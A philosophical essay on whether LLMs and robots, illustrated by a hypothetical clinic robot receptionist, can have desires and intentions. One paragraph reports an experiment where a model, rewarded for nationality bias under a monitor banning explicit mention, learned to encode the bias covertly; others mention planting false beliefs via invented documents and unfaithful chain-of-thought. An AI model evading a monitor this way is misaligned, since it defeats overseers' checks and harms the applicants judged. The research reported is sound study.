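Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system that can act only by producing text could still have desires. They say that much human action now takes place in text, and they see no reason to deny desires to a person who could act only by writing. Some LLMs also control robots. With Google's PaLM-E, for example, a robot arm can pick out a bag of crisps from the objects on a counter when asked.

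The 2026 version of their paper also discusses coding agents, which are LLMs that can use tools such as code editors and web browsers. Such an agent can break a request into smaller tasks, write code across several files, run tests and try another approach if they fail. It often writes out a list of steps and then follows it. One might naturally describe the list as its intention and the finished program as what it wants.

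Goldstein and Levinstein still have doubts, partly because users set these agents' goals. This objection seems weak by itself, since a hospital porter may want to get a trolley to ward six only because someone told him to take it there. But the porter has his own reasons for doing as he is told, such as his wages, and it is unclear whether a coding agent has anything comparable.

They also say that current agents keep no memory between sessions. This counts against agents having stable beliefs, but a desire can be brief. The man in the waiting room, for example, wanted his coffee only for a morning. And some systems built around LLMs do keep memories from one day to the next.

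Goldstein and Levinstein's remaining doubt is harder to answer. They cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt. An agent's behaviour reflects its original training, later fine-tuning, the operator's instructions and the user's request. What looks like a single goal may be a mixture of these influences, in which case no single state would play the role of the desire. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still an open question whether LLMs have the right dispositions to act.

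### What turns a stored sentence into a desire

Suppose a patient tells a robot receptionist, "I want to go home," and the software saves his remark in a transcript. The robot now contains a sentence beginning with "I want", but the robot doesn't want to go home. A representationalist would say this is because the stored sentence doesn't affect the robot's behavior in the right way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some stored sentences do have the right effect. They discuss language agents, which combine an LLM with files that record the agent's goals, observations and plans in ordinary English. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, for such agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals, and the program adds the agent's observations to its memory. The LLM scores these memories for importance, picks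 out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked them what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for its desire is the sentence in its memory that attributes the desire to it. The sentence has a meaning and directly affects behaviour, and one can reason from what the agent wants and believes to what it will do. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires by Fodor's standards, with English as their language of thought.

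Version B of the receptionist could work similarly. Its memory might contain the sentence "You want the patient by the window to stay until the nurse comes."

1. The camera detects movement, and the LLM records an observation: "The patient by the window has put on her coat."
2. The LLM gives this a high importance score because it bears on the goal. It then retrieves two related memories, that the nurse is two minutes away and that the patient was worried about her parking.
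3. It forms a plan to tell her about the nurse and then offer to ask staff about the parking.
4. The robot turns to her and speaks.
5. The software records her reply, and the LLM revises the plan if she keeps walking.
6. When the nurse arrives, the software marks the goal as achieved, and the robot stops trying to keep her there.

An engineer can check whether the stored sentence works as a desire by changing one thing at a time. If she changes the goal to getting the patient to room 3, the same observation should lead the robot to give directions. If she keeps the original goal but adds a false memory that the nurse has come, the robot should stop asking the patient to wait. If she deletes the goal and the robot still says "I want you to wait", it was probably not reporting the goal. Deleting the other patient's remark about going home should not change any of these results.

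One might object that the robot's stored goal may be only a note for the LLM. A "buy milk" note on a fridge also changes what people do, but it has no desires itself and works only because its reader already has some. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the LLM to the agent's cerebral cortex, which suggests the reply that the LLM is part of the agent, so the desire could belong to the whole system of memory, LLM and planner. This reply works only if the LLM can turn the stored goal into a plan without first having to want that goal itself.

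Other philosophers think that desire involves more than a disposition to bring something about. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. Chris Heathwood distinguishes such dispositions from being genuinely attracted to something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as attracted to an action when it reaches that action by reasoning from its basic goals. By that standard, version B's offer to ask about the parking could show attraction, while version A, which plays its line whenever someone stands up, is more like Quinn in the radio example.

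If attraction is a feeling, though, an agent won't acquire it by reasoning. Some philosophers hold that wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it. On this view, a robot that couldn't feel anything would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. They also think we could know that visiting aliens had desires while being unsure whether the aliens were conscious.

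A stricter view holds that a state is a desire only if it does what desires do in humans, as psychologists describe it in detail. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents might fail this test because their internal workings are so different from ours. Critics call the requirement chauvinistic, and it would presumably also exclude many aliens.

### Names that nobody had used before

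Anyone who denies that LLMs have desires and intentions still has to explain how LLM text can have meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared LLMs to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) partly defends this idea. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it comes from the writing of someone who meant him. An LLM's new sentences could inherit their meaning in a similar way, since its words come from human text and it is sensitive to what makes that text intelligible. So writing new sentences doesn't show that an LLM has intentions.

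New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name apparently refers to Robespierre. If the model invented the name, no human writer had used it for him, so the name can't have inherited that reference from the training text. In their other example, an LLM draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. They don't report testing this, but they think it is well within LLMs' abilities.

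On a standard theory associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If GPT-4 had such an intention, the reference of "Marion Starlight" is easy to explain. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could have come from a human being instead:

- It might have come from the people who gave feedback during training, but they expect that models without this feedback could do the task too.
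- The model's creators might have intended its words to refer, but another team could have built the same model just to measure the probability of sentences.
- The user might have intended the new name to refer to whomever the text described, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. A simple version of this idea would also give meaning to a sentence that the wind happened to trace in sand.

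They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these, and they are somewhat sympathetic to denying that the new names refer to anything. Their argument therefore makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that LLMs have intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald use this example to support interpretationism, which requires no particular internal state. A representationalist would ask whether something inside GPT-4 linked the name to Robespierre as it wrote, and whether editing that state to represent Danton would change the facts it gave. Even a positive result would be limited evidence of desire. Suppose the receptionist points to a large blue sofa and tells a child to wait by "the Whale". It may intend the name to refer to the sofa, but that doesn't establish that it wants the child to wait there.

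### How easily instructions change what a model appears to want

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires. A slight change in the wording of a question can make an LLM behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. This matters to representationalists as well as interpretationists, because an internal state that guides behaviour only when the prompt is worded a certain way hardly plays the role of a desire.

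Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had chatbots play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. But ChatGPT-4 tended to request a smaller share as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can adapt their strategies to other players. It also shows that the share a model requests, which might seem to measure what it wants, can depend on what it did earlier. People may also change their minds after playing the other side, so the result doesn't show that the models lack preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest varying the prompts in such games to see which strategies persist.

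Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard to find out what an LLM wants. We know roughly what motivates an animal, such as food and safety, so we can often infer what it believes from what it does. With an LLM, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. And if a chatbot only talks, we can't check what it says against other behavior.

Role-play makes a model's intentions harder to identify. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether a model told to play a liar intends to deceive or is just following an instruction about a fictional scene. They also find that changing the context to test a model's beliefs can change those beliefs. Yet in a 2025 study they cite, Slocum and others trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as true, and the models did not always come to believe the claims, especially when they were implausible.

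It can be just as hard to tell a goal from a trained habit. Smith and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model to approve or reject. The researchers rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. It may have been planning to get round the monitor, or it may simply have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but would want to investigate further.

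Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem of instability. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one instance of a model wants to beat you at chess and another, the next day, wants to write you a poem. On this view, the receptionist's desire would last only as long as its conversation with the patient, but she would still be right that it wants her to stay. Alternatively, a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves it. Its inconsistent statements would then be evidence of lying. To confirm this, researchers would need to know what the model believes, and they disagree about whether LLMs have an internal way of marking statements as true or false. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that studies reporting one are flawed.

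A patient could learn something about how stable the receptionist's goal is by asking it to talk like a pirate. If it tells her in pirate speech to stay in her seat, and still alerts the nurse when she heads for the door, only its manner has changed. But if she tells it that its new job is to help people leave, and it wishes her a safe journey, then its goal depended on the most recent instruction. She would have little reason to say that it had wanted her to stay in any lasting way.

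It may also be unclear whose desire it would be. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a novelist who gives her characters beliefs and desires and works out what each would do next. They deny that the characters really have desires, because the novelist's thoughts about their actions explain everything they do. If an LLM thinks about how a receptionist would behave and makes the robot behave accordingly, the receptionist might be only a character of the LLM's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the LLM is part of the receptionist, not a separate author, as they suggest when they compare it to a cortex. That answer seems better for a robot with its own memory and tasks than for a chatbot that has taken on a role for one conversation.

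### Reading desires from the inside

Version B stores its goal in English, which an engineer can read. If engineers had instead trained a neural network to keep patients in the waiting room, they would have to look for the goal in its activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes a research programme to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or supposing that something is the case, or wanting it to be.

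To identify what the robot wants, one must find the whole proposition and the robot's attitude to it, not just which concepts are active. If its concepts of the patient and of leaving are both active, it might believe that she is leaving, want her to leave, want her not to leave, or merely be supposing that she will.

Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence. The philosopher David Lewis instead imagined working out what a man called Karl believed and wanted from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers adapts this to AI systems by using the computational facts, including a system's weights and activations. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* describes two principles he uses. A state may represent something because it reliably occurs with that thing, or because of how the system uses the state. If a state in a robot was active whenever a patient headed for the door, it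 might represent that she was leaving. If it also made the robot try to stop her, that would help to show what the robot wanted.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. The Decoder gives an example from chess, and one for the receptionist might read:

- Goal: the patient stays until the nurse comes.
- Judgement (80 per cent confident): if I mention the nurse, the patient will stay.
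- Goal: I mention the nurse.
- Action: I mention the nurse.

No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because the system might have infinitely many. A partial log could cover the attitudes that are active at the time, which in a neural network would show up in the activations. Inactive attitudes, which are comparable to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the network's weights. Researchers have several methods that might help, but none can yet produce even a partial log of this kind.

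| Method | What researchers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Alter parts of a network to find where it stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower | It handles individual cases, depends on the prompt and mainly finds belief-like states |
| Probing | Train a classifier to detect a particular proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy | It is hard to generalise and finds only belief-like states |
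| Sparse autoencoders | Separate activations into features, more than 34 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet | They find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but rarely whole propositions |
| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning steps that a model writes out | Models often give false accounts of their reasoning |

These methods are therefore better at finding something like beliefs than something like desires. Even a perfect thought log might not show whether the receptionist has desires, because Chalmers counts goals as "generalized" attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind. An engineer who read an entry marked "Goal" would still need a theory of desire to decide whether the robot wanted what the entry described.

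Researchers might also find no such state. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may find each one by a fresh search through possible moves, without any internal state that represents discovered attacks in general. Similarly, a receptionist's network might learn to keep patients waiting by every sensible means without having any internal state with the content that they stay. An interpretationist would still say that the receptionist wants them to stay, but a representationalist like Fodor would say that it does not.

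## The view that desires require a body with needs and a shared world

The software of version B would run just as well on a laptop in a cupboard. Interpretationists would still judge it by what it does, and representationalists by its internal states, and neither test includes having a body. Many critics of LLMs think both views leave out something essential. Their complaint that an LLM only shuffles words could mean several things.

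People who hold this view may mean that words have meaning only for something that has perceived the things they stand for. They may mean that telling a patient to wait involves intending her to understand, and that such an intention needs a situation which speaker and listener share. Or they may mean that only a living body, for which things can go well or badly, can want anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that people often conflate the complaints about perception and communication under the broad claim that LLMs don't understand language. The difference matters for robots because a camera might address one complaint but not another.

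### Words and the things they stand for

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. He thinks an adult would find this very difficult, though codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts because they already had a language and knew the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, because she would go endlessly from one meaningless string of characters to another. A computer that only manipulates symbols has the same problem. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, as the words in a book do, but nothing to the computer.

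In Harnad's solution, a child who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on her eyes, and these let her tell one horse from another. Through practice and correction, she also learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes her name for anything with those features. If she has learned "stripes" in the same way, someone can tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she should recognise the first one she sees. So words can explain other words, as long as some of them are already connected directly to things.

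Perhaps only a small number of words need this direct connection. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) reports that around 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A person who had learned those words from experience could in principle learn the rest from definitions. An LLM has learned none of them from experience, so on his view the definitions it gives are useful only to its readers. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded for much the same reason.

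Harnad warned in 1990 against trying to solve this problem by plugging sensors, such as a camera, into a finished symbol system, because most of the task is picking out the right things in the world. He now says that adding sensors to an LLM gives it only "toy" grounding, since grounding has to start from the senses and work up. Yoshua Bengio disagreed when Harnad presented these ideas at Mila, Bengio's AI institute. Bengio thought that LLMs had another kind of understanding, and that the methods behind them could also handle sensor input.

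Children may learn in the order Harnad describes, but it isn't obvious that the order matters. Suppose engineers connect version B's word "nurse" to a detector that reliably picks out nurses, and the robot relies on that detector to decide when to stop asking the patient to wait. The robot had the word before it had the detector, yet it can now use the word to deal with actual nurses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, criticise Harnad's solution for a different reason. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is reference, the relation by which "Paris" picks out Paris. A system that links the word "nurse" to an image of a nurse has linked one of its own representations to another, and something still has to make the image about nurses. Harnad had conceded part of this, writing that a sensory copy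 no more means its object than the image in a camera does. He relied instead on the whole system's ability to identify and describe things. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) similarly objects that Harnad's account deals with physical reference and doesn't aim to explain in general how a state can be about something.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some LLMs can refer to things even though they have no senses, especially models further trained on people's ratings of their answers. They argue that such models have the right sort of causal history with the world. This might work because a rater who marks down a false answer about Paris does so because of a fact about Paris. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though they don't claim that LLMs understand anything. *Understanding AI* (2024)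 goes further and credits LLMs with an elementary understanding of the language they produce.

It is therefore unclear whether version B needs its camera for "nurse" to mean nurse. Even if it does, grounding would only help explain how the robot's stored task could be about a real patient. The robot might still represent the patient, as the Othello model represented its board, without wanting anything.

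### Speaking to someone

When a nurse says "wait here", she intends the patient to stay and to recognise that she intends this. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions of this kind. They argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Bender and Koller's best-known example. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to both islanders itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, since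 LLMs often give plausible answers to such questions.

Bender and Koller also emphasise that the octopus has no communicative intent, a criticism that would apply even if its replies were perfect. When it sends the signals for "good idea", it isn't encouraging anyone. It probably doesn't know that the signals are a means of communication.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how speakers keep trying to establish that they have been understood, so that what they have said becomes part of their common ground. The philosopher Carlos Montemayor has argued that speakers build common ground by jointly attending to things and acting together, which systems like GPT-3 do not do.

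In the clinic, a patient might look towards two empty chairs and ask, "Can I sit there?" To answer, the robot has to work out which chair she is looking at. If someone else is about to take it, the robot should tell her, and if she looks puzzled, it should explain again. Cassell's conditions for an embodied conversational agent include responding to nonverbal input and repairing misunderstandings, so a well-built agent has many of the abilities it would need for this exchange.

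A sceptic might say that a robot like this only has a routine for puzzled looks. One could test this by having the patient show in a way the engineers did not plan for that she has understood, such as by hanging her coat back on its hook. If version B stopped explaining in response, it would be adjusting its behaviour to whether she had understood, and not just to a list of cues. An interpretationist would then have good reason to say that it intended her to understand. Version A would have no such intention, because nothing she did would affect what it said.

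It is harder to show that such intentions require a shared physical situation. The name "Marion Starlight", which GPT-4 apparently invented for Robespierre, is some evidence that a model with access only to text can intend its words to refer to someone. People who have never met can also communicate by letter.

A speaker can also intend a listener to understand a request without wanting him to carry it out. An interpreter who translates "please wait here" for a patient intends him to understand it but may not care whether he waits. If version B has a communicative intention, it has at least one intentional state, and we could truthfully say that it meant to tell the patient something. We would need further evidence to say that it wanted her to stay.

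### The Chinese room and the robot reply

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding or any other intentional state. His main example was the work of Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one of these stories, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program of this kind could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. Searle denied that it understood the story and gave the following argument:

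1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English.
2. The rules tell him which characters to send out in response to the characters that come in. He recognises the characters only by their shapes.
3. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the papers a story, questions and answers, and they call the rules a program.
4. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
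5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Some critics replied that Searle is only part of a system that includes the rules and the papers, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know that any of the characters referred to hamburgers.

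Others, at Yale, proposed what Searle calls the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could do something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. They said this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have genuine understanding and other mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to hamburgers because of how hamburgers affect the people who use it. A humanoid with an LLM, cameras and motors is roughly the machine the Yale critics imagined.

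Searle first answers that people who make the robot reply concede his main point. By adding causal connections to the world, they accept that manipulating symbols isn't enough for a mind. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but nobody has told him this. He still follows rules and understands no more than before. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

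We could imagine a clerk inside the clinic's robot receptionist in the same way. He receives a slip of paper with a character on it, looks the character up, and sends out another. A camera produced the first character when a patient stood up, and the second makes the robot turn its head and ask her to wait. The clerk may have desires of his own, such as wanting lunch, but he can't want the patient to stay because he doesn't know that there is a patient.

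Harnad accepts Searle's argument against a program that only exchanges text, but he thinks it fails against a robot with the full range of human abilities. Searle can run the text program himself by carrying out its steps, and report that he understands nothing. But carrying out the robot's program wouldn't make him the whole robot, because the robot also relies on its camera and motors. His failure to understand therefore shows only that one component of the robot doesn't understand.

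Searle could memorise the rules to answer critics who said that the whole system understands Chinese, but he could not memorise a robot's camera. If he used his own eyes and hands instead, he would notice which characters came in whenever someone brought him a hamburger, and he might begin to learn Chinese.

So Searle's argument doesn't rule out desires in a robot, but Harnad's objection doesn't show that any existing robot has them. Harnad has in mind a robot that would match a human being both in conversation and in dealing with physical things, whereas Version B can turn its head, talk sensibly and call a nurse.

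### What robots add to language models

SayCan, a system that Michael Ahn and colleagues built around an LLM, shows how engineers can connect words to actions. When a user tells the robot about a spill, the LLM scores how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge. Because the LLM can't tell whether there is a sponge in the room, a separate component uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are currently feasible. The robot then chooses the action with the best combined score. This connects the word "sponge" to what the robot sees and does. However, the LLM learned the word from text, without ever having cleaned anything or talked to anyone who was cleaning.

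Engineers have since connected language, vision and movement more closely. A vision-language-action model, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics from 2025, turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into commands for the robot's movements. But a robot in 2026 can still talk and move without this close connection. The outside systems that supply Lingxi X2's answers, for example, don't need information about what its arms are doing.

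Putting an LLM in a robot can make it more reasonable to talk about the robot's beliefs. To believe that the nurse is at the desk, an agent must presumably be able to find out if she isn't. An LLM by itself can only compare that claim with more text, whereas a robot can look at the desk, see that it is empty and correct what it said. The same applies to goals. If version B can see whether the patient has stayed, its task depends on what she does, not just on what somebody types about her.

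Whether a robot's words track the things they name depends on how engineers have connected its parts. A robot trained on captioned photographs in which patients usually sit near coats might announce that a patient is waiting whenever it sees a coat on a chair. Its words would track coats at least as well as patients, even though its camera works. A patient could discover this by leaving her coat on a chair and moving across the room.

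### Whose goal is it?

A sign that reads "Please wait here" is about waiting because people use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A nurse's thought that the patient should wait has original intentionality, because it is about waiting whether or not anyone else interprets it. Searle thinks computers have only the derived kind, and that the intentionality they appear to have is entirely in the minds of the people who program and use them. He suggests we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools extend our purposes.

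Many people similarly object to saying that a robot wants something, because the desire might seem to belong to the people behind it. The clinic decided that patients should wait, and the engineers wrote this into version B as a task. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, but whose objectives still come from human design and use. Calling version B an agentic tool recognizes its real capacity to act but doesn't imply that it has humanlike intentions or motives.

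Dennett replies that natural selection designed us too. It gave us a liking for sugar because sugar helped our ancestors survive, but when a child asks for a biscuit, the desire is hers. One might object that natural selection doesn't want anything, so we couldn't have borrowed our desires from it, whereas the clinic does want patients to wait. Upbringing is a better comparison. Parents who hate waste may raise a daughter who can't bear to leave food on her plate. Her desire to finish her food is her own, even though her parents wanted her to have it and instilled it in her.

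Perhaps the desire is her own because it no longer depends on what her parents want. She will go on clearing her plate even if they change their minds. To some extent, this is also true of version B. If the manager decides at four o'clock to send everyone home but nobody tells the robot, it will keep asking the patient to wait even though no one at the clinic wants her to. So the robot's goal can't simply be the clinic's current desire.

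But the daughter can reflect on her habit, weigh it against her wish to eat less and try to change it. Version B has nothing to weigh its task against unless engineers have given it other goals, and they can delete the task at any time. These differences are a better reason to doubt that the robot has desires of its own than the fact that someone designed it.

### Having something at stake

A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs it to stay alive, because it must constantly rebuild itself from what it takes in. According to enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings, sugar is good for the bacterium whatever any observer thinks. They hold that desire begins with organisms for which some things are good and others bad. On this view, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees has no desire to do so, because it would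 be no worse off if the room were at 12.

By this standard, an LLM is unlikely to have desires. Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that even an octopus has motivation that LLMs lack, because it is an organism. An enactivist would presumably reject Frankish's suggestion that an LLM wants to play the chat game.

Searle ties intentionality to biology for a different reason. He holds that it depends on the causal powers of the brain, much as milk depends on the chemistry of lactation. He thinks expecting a mind from a program is as strange as expecting milk from a computer simulation of a cow. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards our brains as machines, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made of something else. But in comparing minds to milk, Searle assumes what he needs to show, that simulating a mind doesn't produce one. His opponents think wanting is more like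 adding, which a simulated pocket calculator really does.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness, too, probably depends on being alive. This matters for desire only if wanting something involves feeling, as it does for philosophers who define desire as a disposition to take pleasure in things. Harnad separates feeling from grounding. He thinks we could be unsure whether even a robot with all our abilities felt anything, and he admits that it is unclear what feeling would add to an explanation of the robot's behavior.

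People also want many things they don't need. The nurse will survive if the patient walks out, and a hunger striker wants something that may kill him. An enactivist can reply that the nurse can care about the patient only because she is a creature to whom things already matter. This is a plausible account of how humans came to have desires, but it doesn't show that desires can't arise in another way. Needs are not enough for desire either. A houseplant maintains itself and needs water, yet few people think it literally wants to be watered. So even someone who thinks desire requires life has to say what else it requires, and may well appeal to flexible behaviour or the right internal states.

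A robot vacuum cleaner that runs out of battery suffers no lasting harm. Its owner can charge it a week later and it will work as before, so returning to its dock when the battery is low is weak evidence that it has needs. A robot would come closer to having something at stake if it had to use energy to maintain and repair itself, and permanently lost whatever it failed to maintain. It might then have to choose between calling after a patient and saving the power it needed to keep existing. An enactivist would have to take seriously the idea that such a robot has desires, though Searle would still ask whether it had the right causal powers.

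### What the body supplies

Versions A and B have identical bodies, so a humanlike shape can't explain the difference between them. A face may make people more willing to credit a robot with desires, but it doesn't connect the robot's words to things, let it detect whether a listener has understood, or give it anything to lose. The table compares both receptionists with an on-screen animated figure whose speech an LLM generates.

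| Agent | Are its words connected to things around it? | Does it respond to a person in a shared situation? | Is anything at stake for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen avatar without a camera | Only through its training and what people tell it | It can respond to what she says, but not to where she looks or points | No |
| Screen avatar with a camera and a way to call staff | Yes, if it uses what it sees to choose its words and actions | Yes, if it checks whether she has understood | No |
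| Version A | No, movement triggers a recording | No, it ignores her reply | No |
| Version B | Yes, if it can recognise the patient and the nurse | Yes, if it checks whether she has understood | No |

The avatar with a camera does almost as well as version B. It can't walk over to the patient or show her to a chair, but it can see her get up, ask her to stay and alert a nurse if she leaves. Anyone who attributes a desire to version B because it can perceive the patient and act on what it perceives should be nearly as willing to attribute one to the avatar. If only living things can have desires, then neither system has them, and the robot's ability to walk makes no difference.

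## The view that attribution rests on social roles and expectations

If a doctor tells a patient that he intends to see her at ten and he hasn't appeared by half past, she can complain, and he owes her an explanation. If she had only predicted rain and the day stayed dry, nobody would owe her one. On a social view of intention, part of what it means to say that somebody intends something is that other people may rely on it, object if the person doesn't follow through, and ask for reasons.

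Many of these expectations come with social roles. The patient expects a receptionist, but not the man in the next chair, to know whether the nurse is running late. When she texts her son that the robot wants her to stay, she is also treating it as the receptionist. She expects it to tell her when the nurse arrives, and she would feel let down if it left her sitting there after the clinic closed. On this view, whether she is right to say that the robot wants or intends anything depends partly on whether it can meet these expectations.

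### Minimal agency

Many philosophers would deny that a robot could take part in a joint activity as a partner. Davidson thought that nobody could have a single intention in isolation. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for example, a person must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and much else. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, object that this draws too sharp a line between having intentions and having none. Infants and some animals seem able to act jointly with others, and on Davidson's account a growing child would have to leap from no intentions to an entire system of them. Strasser and Wilby also reject Searle's biological requirement, because the way living things act may be only one way of acting.

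One proposal is that some machines have minimal agency, which lets them contribute to a joint action with a human despite very unequal abilities. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) quote Strasser's test for this kind of partner, which requires the machine to use social abilities to add to a two-way exchange of social information.

Strasser and Wilby think both the design stance and the intentional stance misdescribe such a machine. The design stance leaves out how rationally it behaves within its own field, while the intentional stance implies that it is rational in every situation, including those it was never built for. They also worry that people who credit a machine with intentions will then hold it morally responsible, although Dennett doesn't draw that conclusion.

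So they recommend an "AI-stance" in between. Someone who takes it assumes the machine is fully rational about means but can't compare, evaluate or reconsider ends. A patient who took the AI-stance towards the receptionist might trust it to find the quickest way to get her seen, but she wouldn't ask it whether the clinic should make people wait at all.

Strasser and Wilby acknowledge a difficulty here. According to Bratman, people collaborate only if each intends the end. Two cooks who make hollandaise together are not collaborating if one is forced to at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can intend an end, because its designers or users supply its objectives. But a person can intend an end that somebody else chose, as the hospital porter does when he delivers a trolley on instructions. Version B's inability to choose its task therefore doesn't settle whether it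 intends the patient to wait.

### Degrees and kinds of agency

Symons and Abumusab also reject the idea that a thing must pass a single threshold to count as an agent. They point out that a driverless car may do well on a motorway but cope badly when an ambulance needs to pass in a narrow street. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect the car to drive partly onto the pavement, which would alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. The car has a lot of one kind of agency but very little social agency. They think social agency is the kind to examine in a chatbot, because a chatbot acts by conversing.

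Symons and Abumusab take their conditions for minimal agency from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity in them, and regulate that activity by some norm. A gliding bird qualifies because it makes small movements to change its path, whereas a cloud just drifts with the air. Symons and Abumusab argue that a chatbot also qualifies because it is a distinct participant in a conversation, influences where the conversation goes, and follows built-in rules, such as the 23 that DeepMind gave its chatbot Sparrow.

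These conditions are very weak. Barandiaran and colleagues think even simple precursors of living cells can meet them, and Symons and Abumusab say an artefact could act adaptively without intentions of its own. Minimal agency may therefore explain why it makes sense to talk *to* the receptionist and not just about it, but it doesn't show that the receptionist intends anything.

Symons and Abumusab add that chatbots generally have no place in human hierarchies. A chatbot may play the part of an assistant or servant, but it isn't anyone's subordinate in the way a human assistant is. Lingxi X2, a robot at a hospital desk, is a less clear case. It has no salary or prospects, but the hospital really has given it the job of directing outpatients, and patients can rely on it to do so.

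### How conversation changes what people attribute

People's expectations of a robot can also change while they are talking to it. Förster, Broz and Neerincx make this point in *Taking a Strong Interactional Stance*, arguing against Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer's view that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet. Förster and colleagues think people already regard robots as a separate kind of thing and learn what a particular robot can do by interacting with it.

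They describe a man teaching the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike humanoid robot. The experimenters had asked him to speak as he would to a two-year-old, and at first he did. When Deechee frowned at a heart, the man said it didn't like that one. During the second session he switched mostly to single words, because he thought they would suit the robot's learning algorithm. But in the fifth session Deechee began saying "done" when he held up a shape, and he told it off, explaining that *he* said "well done" and the robot didn't say "done".

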